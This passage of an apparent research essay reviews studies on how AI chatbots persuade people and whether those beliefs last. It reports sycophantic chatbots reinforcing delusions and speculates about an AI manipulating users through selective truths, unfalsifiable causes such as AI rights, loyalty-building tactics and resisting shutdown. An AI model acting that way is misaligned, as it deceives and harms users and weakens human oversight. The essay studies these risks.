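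Preventing the chatbot from making things up helped, but did not solve the problem. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the two true pieces of evidence supports her. When she says they are safe, there is a 16% chance that both pieces point to danger, leaving the chatbot with nothing else to report. If a truthful chatbot always selects the evidence she will like, these figures imply that once she is more than about 71% sure of the false claim, its reports will on average push her further towards it, even though every report is true.

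Warning the user also helped. In another version, she knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. She was misled much less, and she could tell when a chatbot was extremely sycophantic. But one that flattered her in 10 to 50% of its replies still misled her more often than an impartial one. Carefully selected truths misled this wary user more effectively than made-up claims, probably because they were harder to detect. Real users may be less careful than she was. Brooks eventually suspected that ChatGPT was being sycophantic, but his delusion continued.

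The simulation differs from the original worry because a sycophantic chatbot agrees with whatever the user has just said, so it should also agree with her doubts. When Brooks asked ChatGPT whether his discovery was real, it disputed his doubts instead. That looks more like the consistency that Mehta and colleagues found than simple agreement.

An AI promoting its own cause would have a reason to defend it every time, so it would be more persistent than a flatterer but also easier to recognise. If it gives the same answer whatever the evidence, a careful listener learns nothing from that answer. A subtler AI would concede small points and save its selective evidence for the important doubts. The simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot, which makes her much easier to mislead than someone who can also talk to friends and read the news.

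### Getting out of the habit of checking

People who rely on an AI to check things may become worse at checking them alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news headlines, each with an image, were real or fake. They discussed these items with an AI that tried to lead them to the right answer, then judged new ones without its help.

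The AI raised participants' accuracy by 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. When their first judgement was wrong, they changed it in 81% of conversations. But their accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 percentage points between the first session and the last. Almost all of the decline was in spotting fakes, while their accuracy on real news stayed about the same.

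This is weak evidence that using the AI damaged their skills. Of the 105 people who started, only 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks, and each judged only a few new items per session. The study had no group without an AI, so boredom or harder items in the last session could have produced the same decline. Participants also made the unaided judgements at the end of a 40-minute session, when they may have been tired.

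The results from the start of each session, before anyone had used the AI that day, are more reassuring. Accuracy fell by 6.8 points over the month, but the 95% confidence interval (a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7) includes no change. People may have been relying on the AI during each session and partly recovering before the next. But the study gives no sign that a month of discussing fake news with an AI made anyone better at recognising it alone.

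Participants' own impressions were unreliable. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as people who began sceptical but grew more confident in the AI, and some of them said it had taught them to identify true information. Others noticed that they were leaving the work to the AI, and one described being "fairly passive in this process". If constant users stop checking an honest AI's answers, they will also be less likely to notice when a dishonest one answers their doubts badly. The study did not test this, because its AI always argued for what the researchers had established was true.

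### Doubts from outside the conversation

An AI can answer only the doubts it hears about. A user may argue with a friend, see a prediction fail or discover that an expert disagrees before they next open the app. By then they may have thought the objection through and told other people they have changed their mind. The AI could have prepared them for a familiar argument, but it cannot foresee every event.

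Brooks's recovery began with the experts' failure to reply. ChatGPT could only explain their silence, not end it. Its explanation satisfied him for a time, but it took more and more claims about secret agencies and surveillance to support it. Gemini's answer finally changed his mind, but he consulted Gemini only because the silence had made him want another opinion.

But other people do not always raise doubts. When Brooks told his best friend about the formula, the friend answered, "You might be onto something!" The friend and several others were drawn into the fantasy, and ChatGPT wrote business plans with jobs for them. A chatbot can also separate its user from people who might object. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. On his chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

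Some beliefs are also much easier to disprove than others. Brooks believed that his formula could break encryption and that experts would want to know, and both claims could fail visibly within days. Nothing comparable would disprove the view that an AI deserves legal rights, or that its preferred party would govern best. An AI that wanted lasting support could choose causes like these and avoid promises with deadlines.

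Brooks was also lucky to have a second chatbot that had no record of his discovery. He used Gemini for work because his employer paid for it, and ChatGPT for his private life. If he had used a single assistant that remembered everything he had said in both, he would have had to look elsewhere for a fresh opinion.

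## Can a persuaded person be talked out of it?

Allan Brooks gave up his formula after a second chatbot contradicted the first. In experiments, this kind of counter-persuasion worked well on people whom an AI had persuaded a few minutes earlier. Researchers know much less about people who have held a view for months while an AI defended it.

### A correction within minutes

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had one AI talk people into conspiracy theories and another talk them out again. In the first of their four experiments, 1,092 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. To take part, they had to rate their confidence in the theory between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. They discussed it for about five minutes with a "jailbroken" GPT-4o, which had almost no safeguards left. The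 researchers instructed the AI to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to invent evidence.

When the AI argued for the theory, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points, from about 55. When it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points. The people it had argued into believing then read a notice explaining that the AI might have used false information, and confirmed that they understood. Next, they talked to a new copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript of the first conversation and rebutted its false claims. After this correction, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started.

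In a second experiment, with 814 people and the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points, then fell after a correction to 3.2 points below where it started. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. Corrections from GPT-4o, a much older model, reversed these effects too, so the AI making the correction apparently did not need to be as capable as the one that persuaded people.

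Although people who were talked into the theory and then corrected ended up below their starting point, the original persuasion may still have been raising their belief by 6 to 10 points. They ended only 5.8 points below where they started in the first experiment and 3.2 in the second, while people whose AI had argued against the theory from the outset ended 12.1 and 12.9 points below. The comparison is rough, because the correction concentrated on particular false claims and the other conversations attacked the whole theory.

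### What made the correction easier

The participants had held their new belief for only a few minutes. They had not defended it to friends, acted on it or based other beliefs on it. They had started out unsure, so giving it up only meant going back to being unsure.

They also learned that the AI had probably misled them, and the experiments cannot separate the effect of this news from that of the rebuttals. Warnings do seem to matter. In the two studies in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), some participants first read that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may then give biased or selective information. This warning made them less susceptible when they then discussed politics with an AI that usually argued against their opinion. In *Just the Facts*, however, telling people that the AI would try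 to persuade them made little difference. Learning that an AI has already deceived you may have a stronger effect than either warning, but nobody has tested it separately.

The second AI also knew exactly what the first one had said, including its secret instructions. A worried relative or a journalist would have to guess which of many conversations had mattered most, and would probably have no proof of deception.

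Finally, the first AI had no chance to reply, or to discredit the source beforehand. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) suggests that discrediting a source may take little effort. In that experiment, 2,144 people talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short message claiming that the AI was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. The correction still had most of its effect, but months of warnings from a trusted companion might weaken it more than one short message from a stranger did.

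### Beliefs formed outside the laboratory

Some evidence comes from beliefs that people had picked up on their own. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people soon after two attacks. In the first experiment, they analysed data from 472 Americans who suspected a conspiracy behind the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. In the second, they analysed data from 1,042 who suspected one behind the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist, in September 2025.

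Some of them spent an average of about seven minutes talking to Google's Gemini, which tried to change their minds. Their belief fell 7.0 points more in the first experiment, and 7.5 points more in the second, than that of people who debated whether cats or dogs make better companions. The conversation also reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than a list of facts about the event did. Hardly anything was known about the gunman at the time of the Trump experiment, so Gemini relied less on facts and more on urging people not to draw conclusions too early.

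The researchers suggest that these beliefs may have been easy to change because they had not yet "hardened". Other results give little evidence that older beliefs are harder to change. Belief fell further in *Just the Facts*, although many popular conspiracy theories are decades old. The strongest believers were no harder to persuade in the Trump experiment, and slightly easier in the Kirk one. The amount of good evidence against a belief may matter more than the belief's age. But none of these people had an AI that knew them well and was defending the belief.

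The results one to two months later were mixed. After a second attempt on Trump's life, 270 of the original believers answered a new survey. Those who had talked to Gemini about the first attempt had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second. A month after the Kirk experiment, 872 people answered questions about a recent attack on a church in Michigan, and the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on their suspicions. It seemed to have lowered their belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, but when the researchers adjusted for who had chosen to return, the estimate fell to 2.3 points, which could be chance.

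In these follow-ups, people answered questions about new events and other theories. Their answers test whether scepticism spreads, but cannot show whether people went back to their original belief.

### Doubt is easier to create than confidence

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested GPT-4 on 1,968 people and found that it could lower their confidence in their political views, but found no evidence that it could raise it.

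If this holds more widely, the advantage lies with whoever is trying to change the persuaded person's mind back. An AI that has won someone over has to keep them sure, which is close to the task GPT-4 failed at, while a friend or a rival AI has the task it succeeded at. The American election experiment by Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a chatbot that supported the candidate people already preferred had little effect, while one that supported the opponent shifted their views.

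Part of the explanation may be that someone who is 90% sure can gain only 10 points but can lose 90. The experiment did not test whether an AI can restore confidence that a friend has shaken. A person can also lose confidence without changing their mind, as when someone doubts a party for years but keeps voting for it.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found another asymmetry, in what people were willing to post publicly. In their fourth experiment, 1,272 people wrote an imaginary social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to an AI, and rated how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When the AI argued for the theory, the share who would post in its favour rose by no more than 9 points with any of the four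 models, and even the largest increases could have been due to chance. Yet three of those models had changed private beliefs about equally in both directions.

This is encouraging, because speaking up for a cause is closer to loyalty than moving a slider is. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. That concern would not protect anyone from an AI whose cause was respectable, since people risk little embarrassment by posting, for example, that a popular assistant should stay switched on.

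The people who matter most to a movement may also be exceptions. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from political values. Moderate participants seemed the easiest to convince, while some with more extreme views appeared to become more stubborn when the chatbot disagreed. The researchers inferred this from reading the conversations, so it is a hypothesis more than a finding. It fits Chong and Druckman's older work on political campaigns, *Counter-Framing Effects*, which found that people motivated to form a strong opinion from the first message they heard tended to defend that opinion against later messages from the other side.

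### When two AIs take opposite sides

A person persuaded by one AI could ask another for its view. If both are equally persuasive, their effects might cancel out, as Lazarsfeld and Merton thought rival parties' propaganda did. The closest tests come from research on "debate", a proposed way of supervising advanced AI in which two systems argue and a person decides which is right.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of those views. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, consulted either one AI adviser or two on opposite sides, and then judged the claims again. When there was only one adviser, it was randomly assigned to argue that the claim was true or that it was false. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans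 Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments instead of COVID-19. The table shows the percentage of judgements that were correct.

| Study and format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: one adviser | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Rahman and colleagues: two opposed advisers | 63.2 | 70.1 |
| Carro and colleagues: one adviser | 51.3 | 48.8 |
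| Carro and colleagues: two opposed advisers | 41.3 | 57.6 |

In the COVID-19 study, when a single adviser argued against a person's correct judgement, the person abandoned it about half the time. Adding an opponent prevented much of this among people with mainstream views, who went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Among sceptics, the two formats gave similar results.

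The effects therefore only partly cancelled. People changed their answers less often when they heard both sides, in 24 to 28% of sessions instead of 35 to 38%, and the changes they made tended to be towards the truth. A much smaller experiment also suggests some cancelling. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 16 of 27 people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always disagreed with them, but only 9 of 29 did after talking to one that gave both sides.

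These debates differ in two ways from a contest between AIs for someone's loyalty. Both AIs had the same amount of time, and neither had known the person for a year. The questions also had correct answers, so one side had better evidence and arguments. If the question is whether an AI deserves legal rights, there may be no such advantage, and the outcome might depend more on which AI the person talks to most.

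The earlier model of how repeated contact renews persuasion gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. In that model, an AI that talks to someone every day eventually shifts their opinion by 46 points, with an assumed limit of 50. Suppose an equally persuasive second AI argues for the opposite view, with a limit of 50 points in the other direction. One conversation with the second AI would cut the shift from 46 points to 21. If the first AI then resumed its daily conversations, the shift would rise to 28 points after the first, 37 after the third and about 44 after a week. If the two AIs instead alternated days, the person's opinion would swing about 7 points either side of where it began.

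The same arithmetic suggests a less flattering explanation of the conspiracy experiments. After an AI has raised someone's belief by 13 points, the belief has more room to move down than it had to move up, so an equally strong second conversation would lower it by about 16 points, to 3 points below where it started. The actual results were close to this, so the correction may have had the larger effect partly because it came last.

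The model leaves out what people learn about the persuader. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues relied less on an AI once they saw that it was wrong, so a rival that exposed a lie could do much more lasting damage to the persuader's influence than one that only made good arguments.

A supporter who loses one argument may also keep most of their loyalty. After the debate, Carro and colleagues asked some participants a different question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. A supporter who concedes that an AI was wrong about one scandal may not reconsider anything else it has told them.

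### People who never look for the other side

Counter-persuasion can only work on people who encounter it, and most of these experiments paid people to listen. Even so, in the Trump experiment, 32 people dropped out of the conversation that challenged conspiracy theories and 3 dropped out of the one about cats and dogs, although the first group was only about twice as large. Costello and colleagues call getting people to talk to an AI about conspiracies "a substantial challenge".

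The best evidence on access comes from China, where the government blocks many foreign news sites. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) studied 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave a randomly chosen group 18 months of free access to tools for reaching the uncensored internet.

Free access alone changed very little. Nearly half of the students who received the tools never used them, and almost none of the others spent time on the blocked news sites. Price is probably not the main reason, since such tools cost at most about $25 a month and some were already free.

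Some of the students also received four months of encouragement, first through newsletters about foreign websites and then through news quizzes with small cash rewards. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University, reports that their time on the Chinese edition of the New York Times rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week. They kept reading after the rewards stopped. By the end of the experiment, about 23% of these newly exposed students were paying for access themselves.

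The students also became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan on graduate study abroad. Their reported trust in the government was 21.3% lower than that of students who had not been exposed. The official media carried on as before, so the original source did not have to stop for people to change their minds. However, the students did not become more likely to protest.

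Chen and Yang doubt that fear explains the initial lack of interest, because a few months of modest incentives overcame it. They think students had underestimated the value of uncensored news because they had never read it. Yang told the American Economic Association that people need to be told where to look.

An assistant that chooses what its user reads could take advantage of the same lack of interest without blocking anything. If it answers every question quickly and plausibly, its user has little reason to open a newspaper or another company's chatbot. The students at least knew that the government censored their news, but a user may not suspect that their assistant is leaving things out.

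The assistant would not have to lie either. In the third conspiracy experiment, researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It still raised belief in the theories by an average of 4.6 points, about a third of the jailbroken version's effect, partly by presenting suggestive facts without their context. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which factually accurate AI-written history summaries shifted readers' opinions.

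Someone else, perhaps a friend, would then have to encourage the user to look elsewhere, but a friend may be at a disadvantage. When Jones and colleagues compared advisers on reasoning questions, participants followed the AI's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65% of the time. A record of good advice also increased trust in an AI more than trust in a person. The human advisers were strangers, so a close friend might do better, but it would still be hard to compete with an assistant that had been right about many small things. Another AI might be more convincing than a friend, if the user could be persuaded to try it.

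An honest assistant in the same position could be very useful, because its user would not have to look for corrections. For Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by foreign governments, and the chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time. But they could do this only when asked, and Velez and colleagues found that politics seldom comes up in everyday use.

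People may not pass on much of what they learn. When a student in Beijing was actively reading foreign news and knew about a censored event, their roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that with so little sharing and so little demand for foreign news, the censorship system would remain stable even if many more students had free access to it. But if those students all received the same encouragement too, enough of them would seek out the news for it to reach the entire student population.

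## Do views return when the source is cut off?

If the effect of constant contact lasts only while the contact continues, people's opinions should drift back once it ends towards those of similar people who never had it. If the effect is durable, the gap between the two groups should stay about as wide as it was on the last day of contact.

Follow-ups to single conversations are a small test of whether views return, because the AI never contacted people again. Most of its effect faded. Nobody has run the same test on people an AI had been persuading for months. The closest evidence comes from studies of social media and television, in which researchers cut off or replaced sources that people had used for a long time.

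Tests that cut off the source of a view are harder to interpret than they look, because something else may keep reinforcing it. Someone who loses an AI may keep the friends it found for them, and those friends may continue to support the view. The view would then seem durable, even though it would fade without that support. We therefore need to know what people read and whom they listen to after the source is gone.

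### Switching a feed on and off

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added others from accounts they did not follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

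Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one, so the researchers could study switching in both directions. Of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, 580 switched the algorithm on. Of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, 1,841 switched it off. The table compares each group of switchers with the people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. Differences are in percentage points, except in the last row.

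| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Followed at least one political activist | +2.3 (not distinguishable from zero) | −0.7 |
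| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| All views on policy and current news combined, in standard deviations | +0.12 | +0.02 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views to the right, but switching it off did not move them back, and none of the differences in the right-hand column is distinguishable from zero. The combined effect of 0.12 standard deviations is about a third of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, though the subjects were different.

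Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on which party people identified with, how much they disliked the other party, or how satisfied they were with their lives. The University of St.Gallen's account of the study, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift. Such identities involve more loyalty than an opinion about a current investigation does.

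A small sample is unlikely to explain why views didn't shift back, because far more people switched the algorithm off than on. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the result rules out a shift back to the left of more than about 0.03 standard deviations, a quarter of the shift the algorithm caused in people who switched it on.

### The accounts people kept

To look for an explanation, Gauthier and colleagues compared the content of the two feeds. Posts by political activists took up 5.9 percentage points more of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one, and conservative posts took up 2.9 points more. Posts from news organisations took up 15.5 points less, a fall of more than half. People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow some of the conservative activists it had shown them.

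The researchers then compared the posts that people saw, or would have seen, on the chronological feed. The share from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points (60%) higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm than for people who had never switched to it. If the first group had then turned the algorithm off, they would still have seen much of what it had introduced them to.

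Long-standing users had already chosen whom to follow while the algorithm was making suggestions, and they kept following those accounts after it was switched off. This could explain why switching it off had so little effect on them. If so, the experiment removed the system that had introduced them to the source of their views but left the source in place.

However, no participant switched the algorithm on and later switched it off. The people who switched it on were still using it when they answered the final survey, so their shift of 0.12 standard deviations doesn't show how long the new views would last. The people who switched it off were a different group, and they may have used it for years, since Twitter introduced it in 2016. Seven weeks without it may have been too short to undo its effects. Or the algorithm may never have affected their views much, which would have left little to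 reverse.

The two groups differed in other ways too. People had to choose the chronological feed themselves, and those who did were slightly older and more likely to have a degree. Adjusting for differences like these did not change the results, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that personality might matter. Someone who wants control over what they see might also react more strongly to being switched to an algorithmic feed.

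The effects also seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed their views. This fits what Lazarsfeld and Merton called canalisation, because the algorithm moved people mainly in a direction they already leaned. An AI might similarly have its most lasting effect on people who already half agreed with it.

### Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X experiment, the best-known studies of feeds had all removed something from people already used to it. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, run with Meta, that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months during the 2020 American election. They spent much less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that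 on Facebook the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while the share of uncivil posts fell by almost half. Yet the users' political attitudes, feelings about the other party and knowledge of the election did not change significantly.

A related experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, left the algorithm running but cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. The reduction had no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including belief in false claims.

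The Meta experiments only tested switching the algorithm off, so their results could mean either that it had never changed anyone's views or that it had changed them years earlier in a way that lasted. Many people took the results as evidence that feed algorithms have little political influence. The X experiment suggests the second explanation, because switching the algorithm off had no effect there either, but switching it on did.

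The null results could have other causes. Guess and colleagues thought three months might be too short, and pointed out that participants' friends still had algorithmic feeds and could pass on what they found there. Political news also makes up only a small part of what people see on Facebook.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. They estimated that its share of all news views fell by about 24%. The people who kept the algorithm were therefore using an unusually cautious version for part of the experiment, so their results are a poor guide to the ordinary algorithm's effects. A company that runs a persuasive AI could cause the same problem by changing the model during a study.

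People who left a platform altogether showed some political change. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less politically polarised. In a larger experiment in 2020, people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks reported somewhat less support for Trump, although the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving a platform also cuts off the accounts a person follows there, so these results fit the explanation from X. But people who leave also have more free time, which they may spend on other news or with other people.

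Removing only some posts can also work. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days. Showing people fewer posts hostile to the other party or to democratic norms warmed their feelings towards that party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing people more of these posts had the opposite effect. So at least some feelings that a feed sustains change within days when people see fewer of the relevant posts, even if they have used the platform for years.

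### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Television makes it easier to see what happens when new information stops. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, studied people who watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative American channel, and almost no CNN, which is more liberal. All 763 participants had agreed to watch CNN if paid. In September 2020 the researchers paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch it in the evenings, for up to seven hours a week over four weeks. To collect the money, these participants had to pass quizzes about the programmes, and on average they got 12.4 out of 15 questions right, according to Picot's *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

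About 92% of these viewers were Republicans, and they had been watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week. Even so, they took in much of what they saw on CNN. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel* reports that they became 7 points more likely than the unpaid group to support voting by mail, and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that they also became 13 points less likely to agree that a Biden victory would lead Black Lives Matter activists to shoot many more police officers.

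The viewers' broader loyalties hardly changed. Their rating of Trump fell by 3 points, but the experiment had no detectable effect on how they voted. In *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022), Broockman described them as still liking Trump but thinking "maybe he could do a better job". Their attitudes to race, climate change and policing stayed largely the same.

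Three days after the payments ended, the two groups still differed substantially. Two months later, according to Lempinen, the participants had almost completely returned to their old viewing habits and opinions. Kalla was more cautious, telling Yale Alumni Magazine that the later data were inconclusive, although many of the effects seemed to have gone. The working paper, as quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, reports some evidence that a few people kept watching CNN, but no evidence of a large long-term change.

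If we treat CNN as the persuader, this looks like a maintained effect, since little of it remained after participants stopped watching, even though they had watched more than twenty hours over four weeks. But they also went back to Fox, which presumably gave them its own version of the same events, so the fading may be due as much to counter-persuasion as to forgetting. The German radio studies have the same ambiguity.

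We can also treat Fox as the persuader. When people who had watched it for years saw less of it, some of their factual beliefs weakened within a month. Broockman and Kalla argue that a favourite channel constantly "replenishes" its viewers' partisan beliefs, mainly by choosing what to cover. During the month they studied, CNN spent about 21,000 words on Trump's failure to protect people from COVID-19, while Fox spent about 2,000. An AI assistant that summarises the news could maintain its users' beliefs in the same way, and some of those beliefs might weaken quickly if the users got their news elsewhere.

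Here too, the experiment mixed withdrawal with counter-persuasion, since it paid participants to watch CNN, rather than nothing, in place of some of their usual programmes. The researchers also didn't tell them to avoid Fox, so some may have recorded it for later. And people who accept money to watch a channel they dislike may be more open-minded than other Fox viewers.

By the end of the month, the participants trusted Fox less and were more likely to doubt that it would report on Trump's misdeeds, but they did not like CNN any better. This may explain why so little lasted. They had learned facts from a source they still disliked, and had no reason to go back to it once they were no longer paid.

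The Fox experiment was modelled on one that gave students in Beijing access to uncensored news, but the results differed. Many of the students kept reading the foreign press after the small rewards for doing so had ended. The comparison is loose, because the students were young, had never had such news before and did not lose access to it. Still, it suggests that a temporary incentive has a longer effect when it gives people a source they want to return to.

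### What happens to a habit when the rewards stop

Research on learning offers a different reason to think that constant contact could leave little behind. Suppose one rat gets food every time it presses a lever, while another gets food only on some presses, at random. Both learn to press, but when the food stops, the rat that always got food usually gives up sooner. Psychologists call the fading of a habit that is no longer rewarded "extinction", so they call this pattern the partial reinforcement extinction effect. They have found it in many species and with many kinds of reward.

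The simplest explanation is that the first rat notices the change sooner. If every press has brought food, a single failure is unusual. If half the presses have brought food at random, five failures in a row will happen by chance about once in 32 tries, so the second rat has little reason to stop after five. Another explanation is that the second rat has learned to persist through disappointment, because it has often gone unrewarded, kept pressing and then got food.

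People show the same pattern in simple tasks. In the late 1930s, the psychologist Lloyd Humphreys had students guess whether a second lamp would light up after a first one. It always did for some students, and only half the time for others. When the second lamp stopped lighting up, the students who had always seen it light up soon stopped expecting it to, and the others took longer. Expecting a lamp to light up is closer to holding a belief than pressing a lever is, but it is still far from a political conviction.

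An AI in constant contact with someone is like the lever that always delivers a reward. It answers at any hour, usually agrees, and has a reply to every doubt, as ChatGPT did for Allan Brooks. If the AI disappeared, its user would notice at once and would have had little practice holding on to the view while doubts went unanswered. A human friend who is often busy, or a feed that only occasionally shows something rewarding, might leave a habit that survives longer gaps.

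This argument may not extend from habits to beliefs. The rat stops performing an action, and the closest equivalent for a user is the habit of opening the app. A belief can outlast the habit that produced it. People still know the capital of France years after their teachers stopped praising them for the right answer. Facts and arguments learned from an AI may persist in the same way, even if the person soon stops trying to reach it.

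People can also understand why a reward has stopped, whereas a rat can learn only that the food no longer comes. A user who hears that the government has closed the service may decide that the AI was shut down because it was right. Animals often press a lever harder for a while when the food first stops, and some users similarly protest when a company takes away a model they are attached to. But people who campaign for a lost companion have reasons and can recruit others, so they are doing more than repeating a habit.

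The effect may not always favour an AI's opponents. In other animal experiments, habits with a richer history of reward were harder to disrupt by other means, such as distracting the animals or feeding them beforehand. If people are similar, constant support might leave a habit that fades quickly once the AI is withdrawn but resists competition while the AI is still there. Extinction also doesn't erase what an animal has learned. The habit often returns after a rest or when the rewards start again, so a user who seemed to have lost interest might quickly resume the habit if the AI came back.

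An AI trying to build lasting loyalty could do more than reassure its users. It could sometimes leave a question open, encourage a user to work out the answer alone, or stay away for a few days. The learning research is a reason to expect that people form weak habits when an AI always soothes them, as today's sycophantic chatbots tend to do, but it applies less to an AI that deliberately prepares people to manage without it.

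### What a source leaves behind

What each source changed besides opinions helps explain the results from X and Fox. The algorithm on X led people to follow new accounts, and they still followed those accounts after it was turned off. CNN's temporary viewers learned some facts but didn't form a new habit or gain new trust. The marriages and friendships of the Bennington graduates show how long a change in the people around someone can last.

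People seldom unfollow accounts. In *The Dynamics of (Not) Unfollowing Misinformation Spreaders*, Ashkinaze, Gilbert and Budak (2024) tracked the followers of about 5,000 Twitter accounts that spread false health information. In an average month, people dropped only 0.52% of these connections. At that rate, about 95% would remain after ten months. In the longest follow-up of AI persuasion, only 14% of the change in opinion from one conversation remained after the same time. A connection can therefore last much longer than the effect of a conversation, though the difference in influence may be smaller than these figures suggest, because many people may have stopped reading accounts they still follow.

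If people's connections sustain their views, cutting those connections should have a larger effect than switching off an algorithm. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* supports this with an experiment that paid X users to unfollow highly partisan influencers. The users' feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effect lasted at least six months, perhaps because people who unfollow an account rarely seek it out again. The experiment measured hostility, not views on policy, so it is not directly comparable to the one by Gauthier and colleagues.

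Another source of persuasion could preserve much of the shift after the AI is gone. In the earlier model of repeated contact, with its assumed numbers, daily conversations hold someone's shift at about 46 points, and only 18 are left a month after they stop. If the AI had introduced this person to a friend who argued for the same cause, equally well, once a week, the shift would instead settle at between 26 and 32 points and stay there for as long as the friendship did. The view would still depend on regular contact, but switching off the AI would no longer be enough to end it.

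Real friends are usually less persuasive than the best current models, which out-argue even champion debaters. But someone who left a group of friends would lose company and perhaps help with their children, as well as a source of arguments. People can therefore have strong reasons unrelated to the cause to keep agreeing with their friends.

Changes in whom a person trusts can also remain, and are harder to see. If an AI has persuaded someone that newspapers lie and experts are corrupt, they may keep rejecting those sources after the AI has gone, and so hear little that would change their mind. The Fox experiment shows that a month of different news can reduce trust in a familiar source, but that trust does not automatically transfer to the new one. Someone who lost a trusted assistant might likewise trust nobody, or look for another AI that sounded like it.

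There is little evidence so far that AI chatbots change people's relationships. In the five-day trial by Google DeepMind, some participants became less comfortable asking other people for advice. That could make users more isolated, leaving fewer people around them to reinforce the AI's views after access ends. No experiment has measured whether a persuasive AI changes whom its users befriend or follow.

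## Could the contact be cut in practice?

The company that runs a chatbot can end millions of conversations on the same day by shutting down its servers or closing accounts. A government can order the company to do so, app stores can stop offering the app, and each user can delete it. By contrast, Father Coughlin's discussion groups could have kept meeting in people's homes if he had lost his radio network.

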